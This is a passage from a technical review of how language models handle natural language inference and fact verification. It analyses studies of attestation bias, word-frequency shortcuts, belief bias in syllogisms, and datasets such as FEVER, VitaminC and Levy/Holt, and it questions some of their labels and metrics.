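Models that know the relevant facts can still get the inference wrong. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested six language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on NLI items about medicine. They prompted the models rather than fine-tuning them. For each item, they also asked the models to judge one true and one false statement about the knowledge it required.

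In one item, the premise says that 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine. The hypothesis is that the drug accelerates healing. The effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

which is the average outcome if everyone receives the treatment minus the average if nobody does. The premise gives an estimate of the first term, 40%, and nothing about the second. If half of such wounds heal in two weeks without the drug, it slows healing down.

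Each of the four kinds of inference had ten items, and each model answered every item ten times. The averages in this table come from the published scores for all six models and both prompt styles.

| What the item requires | Accuracy on the inference (%) | Accuracy on the knowledge statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling causes from mere observations | 46 | 93 |
| Combining drug, dose and diagnosis | 5 | 96 |
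| Weighing a clinician's diagnosis against the findings | 24 | 93 |
| Judging which risk is greater | 9 | 86 |

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it. The models score far higher on the knowledge test than on the inference task, but the inference task is also harder. In the knowledge test, the model is given a statement about the missing comparison group and only has to judge whether it is true, so guessing scores 50%. In the inference task, the model has to think of the comparison group itself and choose among three labels.

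Some of the labels are also doubtful. The paper defines a contradiction as a pair of statements that cannot both be true in any possible situation. The wound item is neutral by that definition, because the drug may well speed up healing, and the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as the correct answer. But the paper's template for such items labels them contradictions.

The same problem affects an item about a woman with severe kidney disease who takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The hypothesis is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The label is "contradiction" because the dose could cause a dangerous build-up of acid in her blood. But a dangerous dose can still lower blood sugar, so a strict reader could defend "neutral".

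In the items about risk, some hypotheses attribute the highest risk to a common but minor side effect rather than a rare and serious one. The researchers label these hypotheses contradictions because they define risk as the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it does. In medical statistics, however, "risk" often means only the chance. On these items o3 scored 0%, while Llama 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, scored about 26%. The stronger model may have done so much worse because it defines risk differently from the researchers.

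The scores therefore mix failures to use knowledge with disagreements about what the labels mean. The wound item shows a failure whichever label is correct, because two answers to the same premise and hypothesis contradicted each other. One was that the inference fails because there was no control group, and the other was that it holds because 40% of the wounds had healed. Yet the models nearly always recognized the need for a comparison group when a statement mentioned it.

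## When remembered facts and word frequency take the place of the premise

Knowing a fact can also make a model worse at inference. A model that remembers that Google owns YouTube may judge that "Google owns YouTube" follows from any premise about the two companies, even "Google praised YouTube". Researchers call this attestation bias, the tendency to answer "entailment" because the model remembers the hypothesis as true. Such a model applies the threshold of the two-part evidential standard but ignores whether the premise makes the hypothesis more likely. The more facts a model knows, the more hypotheses pass the threshold before it reads any premise.

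### The random-premise test

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in three of the largest language models of the time, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used the Levy/Holt dataset, where each sentence has a predicate (usually a verb phrase) connecting two things. The premise and hypothesis share these two things, so the label depends only on the predicates. The team kept only the pairs where entailment holds in one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the other way round.

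The test works like this:

1. Ask the model, without a premise, whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown. If it answers "true", the hypothesis counts as attested for that model.
2. Replace the predicate of the premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of things. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remains "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
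3. Ask the model whether the new premise entails the hypothesis. The answer should now almost always be no.
4. Compare how often it wrongly answers "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the others.

LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to make this mistake when it classified the hypothesis as attested, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely.

When the team read the new pairs, they found that 9.6% of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident and another 3.8% were hard to decide. The accidental entailments may be concentrated among the attested hypotheses, because a vague hypothesis such as "George Bush has been to Texas" is likely both to be true and to follow from a random premise. If 15% of the attested hypotheses and 5% of the others followed from their premises, a perfect model would answer "entailment" three times as often for the attested ones.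 The ratios alone therefore can't show how large the bias is.

Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem by changing the names and leaving the predicates alone, which keeps every label the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" just as surely entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". This table gives the percentage of entailed pairs that each model accepted:

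| Model | Original names | Placeholders ("location X") | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

A model that judged only the predicates would score the same in every column. GPT-3.5 instead lost 37 points when common names replaced the original ones. All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones, so they were worse at drawing simple inferences about things they had learned more about. Perhaps a model has learned enough about Helsinki to treat the claim that it exports apples as unlikely, but too little about an obscure place to do the same.

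McKenna and colleagues prompted these models with four worked examples and did no fine-tuning. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the bias must come from pretraining and not from NLI labels. GPT-3.5 still had the bias after further training, and telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake. The team speculate that a similar effect may have helped some of the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018, which would then have used memory as well as giveaway words.

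### How much of a score depends on memory

A model can often label a pair correctly from memorized facts alone. The premise "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that has merely memorized who owns YouTube gets the label right. The premise "Apple owns Samsung" does not entail "Apple bought Samsung", and the model gets this label right too, because it has memorized no such purchase. If the premise and hypothesis in either pair are swapped, memory gives the wrong label.

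McKenna and colleagues divided the Levy/Holt pairs this way and scored each group on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Memory right, original names | Memory wrong, original names | Memory right, placeholders | Memory wrong, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

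With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were close to guessing on pairs where remembered facts suggested the wrong answer. Replacing the names with placeholders narrowed the gap between these pairs and those where remembered facts suggested the right answer. It removed 40 of LLaMA's 57 points of difference and 36 of PaLM's 48, but only 26 of GPT-3.5's 74. A model can hardly remember whether "location X" exports "food Y", so the remaining gap means that the first group of pairs must also be harder for some other reason.

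The effect was also smaller on the pairs from PASCAL's 2005 challenge. PaLM scored 87.1 when the facts it remembered pointed to the correct answer and 83.4 when they pointed to the wrong one, though GPT-3.5's score still fell by 37 points.

### Why frequent verbs look like conclusions

When the models couldn't use memory, they seem to have relied partly on how common the words were. McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholders, so that neither the predicates nor memory gave any reason to accept the hypothesis. The models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the premise's predicate was clearly rarer than the hypothesis's as when it was clearly more common. The team estimated these frequencies from Google's word counts for books published since 1950.

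This rule works surprisingly well, because rare words tend to be specific and common ones general. Whoever whispers to a friend also talks to that friend, so "whisper" entails "talk", and "talk" is the more frequent verb. The frequency of a verb v in text is roughly

f(v) = P(event) × P(v | event)

where P(event) is how often writers describe an event of that kind, and P(v | event) is how often they choose v to describe it. Every whisper is a case of talking, so the first factor can't be smaller for "talk". The second factor has no such guarantee. "Rosa ate the soup" entails "Rosa consumed the soup", but "consumed" is much rarer, because people seldom choose it for soup.

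Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared the frequencies of verbs in WordNet, a database of word relations. General verbs were about three times as frequent, on average, as the specific verbs that entail them.

The frequency rule is therefore not an annotation artefact, since it doesn't come from how people wrote a dataset. Using it doesn't amount to understanding either, because a program could apply it with only a table of word counts and no information about what "whisper" means. The rule also fails when a negation reverses the inference. "Rosa didn't talk to Tom" entails "Rosa didn't whisper to Tom", even though "whisper" is rarer than "talk".

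### Training on entailments that are false in the world

If attestation bias arises because true hypotheses are so often entailed, training data without that correlation should weaken it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, built such data without human labellers. An entailment graph is a set of links between predicates that programs have extracted from large amounts of text, such as the link from buying a company to owning it. A program fills in random names of the right kind, which could give the premise "Toyota bought Spotify" and the hypothesis "Toyota owns Spotify". The premise entails the hypothesis even though the hypothesis is false, so a model that relies on memory instead of the predicates gets the training pair wrong.

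Fine-tuning on these counterfactual pairs reduced attestation bias in random-premise tests. It also improved results on Levy/Holt, with both original and swapped names. SNLI scores improved little or not at all, which makes sense because SNLI's captions describe unnamed people and dogs, and models have no memorized facts about them.

So fine-tuning on inference data can change how much a model relies on what it knows. But the new data had a pattern of their own. Cheng, Wang and Steedman measured the average frequency of the verbs in four datasets:

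| Dataset | Entailed pairs, premise | Entailed pairs, hypothesis | Other pairs, premise | Other pairs, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | 36.1 | 209.1 | 109.4 | 32.8 |
| Levy/Holt | 10.0 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| RTE | 60.9 | 62.2 | 73.0 | 60.1 |
| MultiNLI | 69.3 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 65.8 |

In all four, the verbs in the hypothesis are more frequent when the label is entailment and less frequent when it isn't, but the size of the difference varies widely. In the counterfactual pairs, the verbs of an entailed hypothesis are nearly six times as frequent as those of its premise, while in MultiNLI they are only 5% more frequent and in RTE 2%. A model could therefore learn the frequency rule much more easily from the counterfactual pairs than from MultiNLI.

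### What fine-tuning does to the frequency rule

Cheng, Wang and Steedman fine-tuned several models and tested them separately on the Levy/Holt pairs that the frequency rule labels correctly and on those it labels incorrectly. The scores reflect how well a model ranks entailed pairs above the others, and random ranking should score about 50.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Rule gives right label | Rule gives wrong label | Gap |
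|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | nothing further | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| | counterfactual pairs | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| | RTE | 74.0 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| | MultiNLI | 72.3 | 58.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | nothing further | 73.5 | 65.0 | 8.5 |
| | counterfactual pairs | 80.8 | 62.2 | 18.6 |
| | RTE | 73.1 | 61.7 | 11.4 |
| | MultiNLI | 74.1 | 61.9 | 12.2 |

They conclude that fine-tuning on NLI data makes models rely more on word frequency, which limits the models when frequency is misleading. The gap widened every time, but a gap can widen in different ways.

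After training on the counterfactual pairs, LLaMA-3-8B's gap between easy and hard pairs nearly doubled, because the easy pairs improved by 11.2 points and the hard ones by only 0.8. If training had only made the model rely more on frequency, the hard pairs should have got worse. Suppose that better inference from the predicates added a points on all pairs, and that extra reliance on frequency added b points where the frequency rule is right and subtracted b points where it is wrong. Then a + b = 11.2 and a − b = 0.8, so a is 6.0 and b is 5.2. By this rough estimate, slightly more than half of the improvement on easy pairs came from better inference. The true share may be higher, because if the training mostly taught inferences from specific verbs to general ones, it would have helped more on the easy pairs even in a model that didn't use frequency.

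By contrast, after training on ordinary NLI data (MultiNLI or RTE), both models scored about the same as before or slightly lower on the easy pairs, and lost 3 to 4 points on the hard ones. The same calculation puts b at only 0.6 to 2.1 points, and a is negative in all four cases. MultiNLI training seems to have made these models slightly worse at Levy/Holt in general and slightly more dependent on frequency. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs, although all four are in the same direction. Larger models may also be less affected, since LLaMA-3-70B's gap grew only from 13.7 to 15.6 points even after training on the counterfactual pairs.

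The mistakes offer some further evidence. Among the entailed pairs that the DeepSeek model got wrong, the hypothesis's verb frequency exceeded the premise's by 44 on average before MultiNLI training and by only 5 afterwards. The entailments it still missed were mostly ones that frequency did little to support, as one would expect if it had come to rely on frequency more. But among the non-entailed pairs it got wrong, the average difference in the direction the rule predicts rose from 17 to 28, which is evidence against greater reliance on frequency. A few very common verbs can also shift such averages considerably.

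### Using true examples to test an inference

Instead of training the bias away, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to make use of it. A model that answers from memory should do best when the premise is about something it remembers, so their method supplies such premises:

1. Have the model rewrite the premise with other names that make it true. "Toyota bought Spotify" might become "Microsoft bought LinkedIn" and "Facebook bought Instagram".
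2. Change the names in the hypothesis to match, and ask about each new pair.
3. Combine the answers into one answer about the original pair.

If every remembered buyer also owns what it bought, then buying probably entails owning. This approach raised overall scores and roughly halved the gap between pairs where memory is right and pairs where it is wrong, but scores stayed low on pairs where memory is wrong.

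A model that generalizes from remembered examples can miss counterexamples. Suppose the premise is that Paris is the capital of France, and the hypothesis is that Paris is the largest city in France. The model might recall London and Tokyo, each of which is both the capital and the largest city of its country, but not Canberra, which is Australia's capital but not its largest city. It would then wrongly accept the inference.

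The method also made the frequency bias worse. McKenna's team saw the same effect when they hid the names. The average gap on Levy/Holt between pairs that follow the frequency rule and pairs that oppose it widened from 10 to 16 points. Models that can no longer use one shortcut apparently rely more on another.

### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

Logic offers a cleaner test of whether knowledge displaces the premises, because validity, which is entailment in the strict logical sense, doesn't depend on facts at all. People find it hard to judge validity without being swayed by whether they believe the conclusion, and psychologists have studied this belief bias since the early 1980s. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion,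 of four types:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Belief and logic agree in the syllogisms about robins and mice but conflict in those about whales and roses. The researchers defined belief bias as a model's accuracy when the two agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. This difference was under 2 percentage points for the four best models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged 99.6% of all the syllogisms correctly. Among the weaker models, it reached 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

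Most of those larger figures have little to do with belief. Half of the 160 syllogisms used nonsense words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms on which belief and logic agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 on which they conflict are valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a "belief bias" of 52 points, even though it ignored the content of the syllogisms.

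Llama 3.2 3B was close to being that program, since it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Its tendency to reject syllogisms would by itself produce about 43 of its 47 points. By the same calculation, this tendency accounts for about 23 of Llama 3.3 70B's 32 points, so belief may explain some of the rest. The result for the best models is more reliable, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't have much bias of either kind.

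SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to this problem. In one training example, not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. The organisers measured a "content effect" that averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. It therefore also includes any general leaning towards "valid" or "invalid". As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the final score was

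score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

which penalises even a slight effect severely. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, gave the English arguments to Gemini 3 Flash and asked for a direct answer. It was right 98.4% of the time with a content effect of 2.1, for a final score of only 46. But the test had about 190 arguments. If they were divided evenly among the four types, a single mistake would change the accuracy for one type by about two points, so an effect of 2.1 is close to the smallest that anyone could have measured.

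Muhamad's team counted four mistakes by Gemini. In two, it accepted a plausible conclusion that didn't follow. In the other two, it rejected a valid argument, apparently because of the phrase "a number of". Repeated runs produced different mistakes. Belief affected the model more when the test added irrelevant sentences and used twelve languages, with accuracy falling to 87.0% and the content effect rising to 7.3.

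The team got a perfect score in English by having a fixed program, rather than the model, judge each argument. Gemini only rewrote the argument with letters, as in "All B are A", and the program looked up whether that form was among the 24 valid ones out of 256. This stops belief from influencing the verdict, but it doesn't teach the model anything.

Fine-tuning on labelled inferences can teach a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises without being swayed by world knowledge, at least when the arguments have few possible forms. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small classifiers based on mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of DeBERTa, that were fine-tuned on syllogisms generated by a rule-based program. The training also penalised them for treating plausible and implausible arguments differently. The classifiers judged every argument correctly in English,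 in English with irrelevant sentences added, and in twelve languages, so plausibility did not affect their accuracy. Accuracy fell, to 89.1%, only when the multilingual arguments also contained irrelevant sentences. The classifiers learned this standard because world knowledge did not help them predict the labels in their training data, as it often does in SNLI and MultiNLI.

Writing out the reasoning doesn't reliably have the same effect. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to think step by step often produced steps that looked logical but still led to the believable answer.

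### When the text and memory disagree

Newer models usually follow a text that contradicts what they remember. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models gave the answer in the supplied passage at least 94% of the time, even when they were highly confident in a different one. The paper also cites earlier work in which even unrelated text before a question led six models to drop their learned answer in over 60% of cases.

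These results can be consistent with attestation bias. A passage that contradicts a memory contains another answer for the model to repeat, whereas "George Bush resided in Texas" leaves open whether he is a politician. A model could follow the passage whenever it explicitly contradicts a memory and still use its memory to fill in whatever a premise leaves open.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of when memory should outweigh the evidence in the prompt. It treats the counts of what occurred together in the pretraining text as a prior probability. If pretraining favours one answer by 50 to 1 and the prompt favours another by 10 to 1, a model that multiplies the odds still prefers the remembered answer by 5 to 1. This is sound reasoning for deciding what is true, but the task in NLI is to judge what the premise supports, and there the prior should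 count for much less.

Language models can also fail to revise conclusions that didn't come from pretraining. *DERELAB* (2026) tested defeasible reasoning, in which later information can overturn an earlier conclusion, and found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The bias was strong in both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini on rules with exceptions, but much weaker on simpler questions about what a category inherits from a broader one. When new evidence counted against its earlier conclusion, GPT-5-mini recognized this 95% of the time but gave the correct revised answer only 20% of the time.

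## Whether trained models notice missing or changed evidence

If a model applies a standard of evidence, its verdict on a claim should depend on the evidence and not only on the claim's wording. The random-premise test replaces the whole premise. Researchers have also tried smaller changes, such as deleting a date, reversing a single fact or adding a sentence. Most of them worked on fact verification, a form of NLI in which the premise is evidence, the hypothesis is a claim to check, and the labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

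The best-known dataset of this kind is FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting or altering facts from Wikipedia. In a second stage, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from looked for sentences that settled whether it was true. They had to ask whether those sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true", a threshold stated in words. A full fact-checking program must also find the evidence, but most of the studies below give the model the evidence and test only its judgement.

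### How "not enough information" differs from "neutral"

A hypothesis is "neutral" if one given premise neither entails nor contradicts it. FEVER's annotators chose "not enough information" only if nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. "Shakira is Colombian" is neutral given a sentence about her record sales, but in FEVER it would count as supported, because another Wikipedia sentence gives her nationality.

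FEVER's annotators were also supposed to leave their own knowledge out. The guidelines recommend labeling "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence is "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", since a person can have two citizenships. Refuting the claim would take more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship. SNLI's workers might well have called this pair a contradiction. The guideline is a little odd, because it relies on the outside knowledge that dual citizenship is possible.

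Other datasets have also had trouble separating refuted claims from claims with too little evidence. *HoVer* (2020) pairs the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director with evidence that an English director made one of his films that year. Bale could have made a second film, so the evidence doesn't refute the claim. In a check of 100 items, a new annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time, and *HoVer* merged the two labels into "not supported". *FEVEROUS* (2021), which adds tables to the evidence, allows annotators to refute a claim without an explicit contradiction, so the verdict depends partly on what they expect a Wikipedia page to mention.

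"Neutral" can also cover both pairs that lack evidence and pairs with conflicting evidence. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) separates pairs where a reader finds no strong reason for either verdict from pairs where the reader finds strong reasons for both.

### Verdicts from the claim alone

FEVER has the same weakness as SNLI. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without evidence, and it labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. About a fifth of the training claims are refuted, but 83% of the uses of "did not" and 87% of "refused to" occur in refuted claims. Thorne and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a writing tool that highlighted claims containing "not", which may be why some writers used "failed to" and "refused to" instead.

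A claim-only model might also use stored facts to classify a claim as false. To estimate how much such facts help, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler network with pretrained word vectors and again with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so facts stored in the vectors explain little of its score.

They then built a test in which the claim alone gives no clue to the right answer. For example, they took the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting evidence, then added a second claim that he is American and fictional evidence to support it. Each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other. Three leading models scored 81 to 86% on ordinary supported and refuted claims, but only 56 to 59% on the new pairs.

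The models did better than these near-chance scores suggest. Each original pair yields three new ones. A model that reads only the claim, and got the original pair right, must get the original claim wrong with the new evidence. It can get the new claim right with only one of the two pieces of evidence, so it can score at most 33% on the new pairs. The researchers started only from pairs that one of the models, NSMN, had labelled correctly, so its score of 58.7% shows that it used the evidence, though unreliably.

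*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar result for RoBERTa, which scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

### Two versions of the same sentence

Wikipedia editors often change a fact and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used about 107,000 such edits to build the VitaminC dataset. In one, an editor updated worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million Priuses, and the new one refutes it. The team made more pairs by rewriting evidence from the FEVER dataset to reverse the verdict on a claim.

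They trained two sizes of ALBERT, another successor of BERT, on different datasets. The table shows the percentage of real Wikipedia edits each model classified correctly, and the percentage of FEVER claims on which it changed its verdict when the rewritten evidence required a change.

| Training data | Smaller model, accuracy | Smaller model, verdict changed | Larger model, accuracy | Larger model, verdict changed |
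|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 44.9 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 63.4 |
| FEVER | 54.8 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| FEVER and MultiNLI | 55.9 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 70.4 |
| VitaminC | 86.2 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 89.6 |

About half of the test pairs from real edits are "supported", so always giving that answer would beat both models trained only on MultiNLI. Some of their errors may come from the different meaning of the third label. That difference can't explain the errors in the last column, where the larger model kept its original answer more than a third of the time after the evidence had been reversed.

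VitaminC improves results partly because its training data include rewritten FEVER evidence like that in the test. But the larger model also did better on a separate set of claims that other researchers had written to make FEVER models fail. It scored 82.5% after training on VitaminC, 72.6% after FEVER and 53.5% after MultiNLI. The same pretrained network could learn to follow small changes in the evidence, but after training on ordinary NLI labels it did so only some of the time.

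### Evidence with a piece missing

Deleting evidence is a more direct test of a threshold than reversing it, because nothing in the remaining text points to the opposite verdict. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, did this in four steps:

1. Train BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC.
2. Take test claims that all three models judged correctly, and delete either a whole sentence of the evidence or an optional part of one, such as an adjective or a date.
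3. Collect 1,000 cases where all three models kept their verdict, 1,000 where all three switched to insufficient evidence, and 1,000 where they disagreed.
4. Ask three people whether the remaining text is still enough, without using anything else they know.

When all three models treated the evidence as insufficient, people agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three kept their verdict, people found the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases (43%). The models were much more likely to treat insufficient evidence as sufficient than the reverse. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of case, so the 43% isn't the models' error rate over all deletions.

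The models were worst at detecting missing sentences. When all of them kept their verdict after a deletion, people judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 69% of cases where a sentence was deleted and 26% where a phrase was deleted. For example, one claim is that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. One sentence in the evidence identifies the album as Pink Floyd's, and another gives 1965 as the year the band formed. Without the first sentence, nothing connects the album to the band, but a model can still answer "refuted" if it learned in training who made the album.

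Among the types of phrase removed, models detected missing dates best (63%) and missing adverbs worst (21%). If a claim says that someone "heavily revised" a screenplay, and "heavily" is removed from the evidence, the two still match in nearly every word. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models relied either on patterns in the claims or on facts from pretraining, but their experiment can't show which.

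Adding examples with deleted evidence to the training data helped. The team counted a deletion as damaging if the other two models classified the remaining evidence as insufficient. BERT's score on the HoVer deletions rose from 58 to 75 out of 100, and its score on ordinary HoVer claims rose by about a point.

### What counts as missing in the training data

FEVER's third label is for claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. These claims have no evidence attached, so training a model on them requires adding some text. Thorne and colleagues used either a random sentence from Wikipedia or one from the page closest to the claim, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

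Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models on scientific claims and varied only the text paired with the label "not enough information". They then tested the models on 54 claims, each paired with evidence that was on topic but, as two people had confirmed, did not settle the claim. The table gives the percentage of these claims for which each model answered "not enough information".

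| Training examples of "not enough information" | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 96.3 |
| A fixed message that there is no evidence | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6 | – |
| Related passages that don't settle the claim | 77.0 | 90.0 |
| A mixture of all kinds | 91.5 | 85.6 |

Models trained on the fixed message correctly classified every test item with the same message. They had learned to recognise the message, and treated any real passage as enough evidence for a verdict. DeBERTa gave "not enough information" an average probability of only 1.3% on the 54 claims.

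Qwen, a general language model, could recognise insufficient evidence before any fine-tuning, but lost that ability when trained on the fixed message. Its original score of 96.3% overstates the ability, because it gave this answer for 45% of all test items when only 34% called for it. Training on the mixture brought the share down to 34% and made the model much better at recognising refuted claims. Depending on the examples, fine-tuning can therefore correct how readily a model gives a verdict or almost stop it from giving that verdict. The difference between 96% and 1% is clear, but 54 items are too few to rank the better methods.

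### New evidence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion

Evidence can also change when someone adds to it. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset, built mostly from existing pairs and statements, that tests defeasible reasoning this way. For about 10,000 SNLI pairs, nearly all neutral, crowdworkers wrote "updates" that made the hypothesis more or less likely without contradicting the premise.

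In one pair, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Adding "The men are holding pitchforks" strengthens the hypothesis, and adding "The men are studying a tour map" weakens it. Suppose the premise alone makes it 30% likely that the men are farmers. If farmers in such scenes hold pitchforks 10% of the time and other men 0.5% of the time, the pitchforks raise the probability to 0.03/0.0335, or about 90%. If farmers study tour maps 1% of the time and other men 10%, the map lowers it to 0.003/0.073, or about 4%.

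In the notation of the two-part standard, an update u is a weakener if P(h | p, u, K) is lower than P(h | p, K). The task therefore tests only relevance, and a model can answer correctly without a threshold for what counts as enough evidence.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on these updates, distinguished strengtheners from weakeners 81.6% of the time on the SNLI items, close to the 83.6% for people. It scored 79.7% without the premise and 65.1% from the update alone, where guessing scores about 50%. Because the premise added only 1.9 points, the score is very weak evidence that the model combined new evidence with old. The small gain isn't necessarily a fault, since a tour map counts against farming whether or not there are hills.

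Writing updates was harder. People judged that 64% of the updates from a fine-tuned GPT-2 had the intended effect, compared with 83% of those written by people. For about a third of the SNLI items, GPT-2 models included the same sentence in both their five best strengtheners and their five best weakeners. BART, another pretrained model, did so for over 99%. No sentence can make the same conclusion both more and less likely, so these models had often learned what a relevant sentence looks like without learning whether it strengthens or weakens the conclusion.

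### The assumption that links a reason to a claim

A reason often supports a claim only under an unstated assumption, called a warrant. In one task, a model reads a reason and a claim and picks the warrant that connects them. For example, the reason "People can choose not to use Google" supports the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" if other search engines don't redirect to Google. If they all do, the same reason supports the opposite claim.

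Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on this task's 1,210 training items. BERT's best run scored 77%, just below the 80% scored by people without training. When BERT was given only the two warrants, without the reason or the claim, its best run still scored 71%.

The strongest clue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one warrant contained it, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those items. In the test set, such warrants were correct only 52% of the time, so BERT's score there must have come mostly from other clues.

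Niven and Kao cancelled all such clues at once by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated. The correct warrant for the negated claim, "Google is a harmful monopoly", is the one that was wrong for the original, so every word in the warrants now occurs equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50% and its best run to 53%, no better than chance.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair description of what it learned from these 1,210 items, but using the clues helped BERT on the training data, so the result can't show that it was unable to learn the task. The result also doesn't show what NLI training would have contributed. The best earlier systems reused networks trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, and one averaged 71%, but Niven and Kao didn't test any of those systems on the balanced items.

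### Checking generated statements against documents

Checking a language model's summary or answer against a source is NLI with a document as the premise, and developers often use NLI models for it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that these models usually train on pairs of sentences and do worse when the evidence is spread over several sentences or a whole document.

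*Faithful by Design* (2026) applied NLI scores to summaries of clinical trials by three large models. Average entailment scores were only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1. The paper interprets this as a sign that most sentences were weakly grounded in the trial record, but it could also mean that the NLI model failed to recognise support in a long record. People had rated 51 summaries, and the NLI scores were least related to their ratings for unsupported claims. This is surprising because the "neutral" label is meant to cover plausible statements that the source doesn't mention.

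Purpose-built checkers do better. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model with 770 million parameters that matches GPT-4 on a collection of ten datasets of human-labelled statements, at about 1/400 of the cost. Some of its training examples came from a procedure that makes the verdict depend on a single sentence:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
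3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all the sentences. The document supports the claim.
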